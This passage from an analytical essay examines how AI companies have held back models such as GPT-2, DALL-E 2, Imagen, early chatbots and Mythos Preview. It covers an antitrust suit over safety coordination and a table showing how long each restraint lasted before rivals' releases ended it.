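The United States government, the obvious body to enforce restraint, has declined to do so. Condon reports that Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

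The companies also face legal risk when they coordinate on their own, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit doesn't prove that such an agreement exists, but it makes it riskier for a company to tell a rival privately that it doesn't intend to go first, which might have prevented OpenAI's hurried launch in 2022.

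### The cases compared

| Who held back what | For how long | What rivals did | How long restraint lasted after that | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Nine months in 2019 | Published a model of the same size, then larger ones | About eleven weeks | Full release, on OpenAI's schedule |
| OpenAI, DALL-E 2 | Just under six months in 2022 | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion | About five weeks | OpenAI dropped the waitlist |
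| Google, Imagen | About 20 months from May 2022 | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion | About 17 months | Google added it to Bard |
| Google and Anthropic, chatbots | Google from 2020, Anthropic from mid-2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Under four months | Both released |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview and its successors | Since April 2026 | OpenAI sold Astra with extra safeguards | Three months so far | Still restricted, with a safeguarded version on general sale |

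A company acting alone has usually kept a capability from the public for only a few months. The public got something comparable about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, three months after Google presented Imagen and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ChatGPT appeared about three months after Amodei decided to withhold Claude. The exception is Google's early chatbots, which stayed private for almost three years before ChatGPT. For most of that time, no competitor had both an equally good chatbot and a plan to release it.

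How long a company waits after a rival's release seems to depend on how much business the rival can take from it. Google waited longest with Imagen, which mattered little to its search business, and moved quickly on chatbots, which threatened that business. OpenAI could finish its GPT-2 schedule because it had nothing to sell. It had begun charging for DALL-E 2 in July, and it opened up access within weeks of a rival's release. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they leave out any model that a company has withheld secretly.

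Restraint has so far held best for the most dangerous uses of Mythos, which Anthropic still limits to vetted organisations, and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on Astra. A company can keep up limits like these more easily than it can withhold a whole chatbot, because it can sell the rest of the model, its rival is restricting similar uses, and the government has shown that it will intervene. In 2022 Anthropic could not have held back only the dangerous part of Claude and sold the rest, because Amodei feared the race that any popular chatbot would start.
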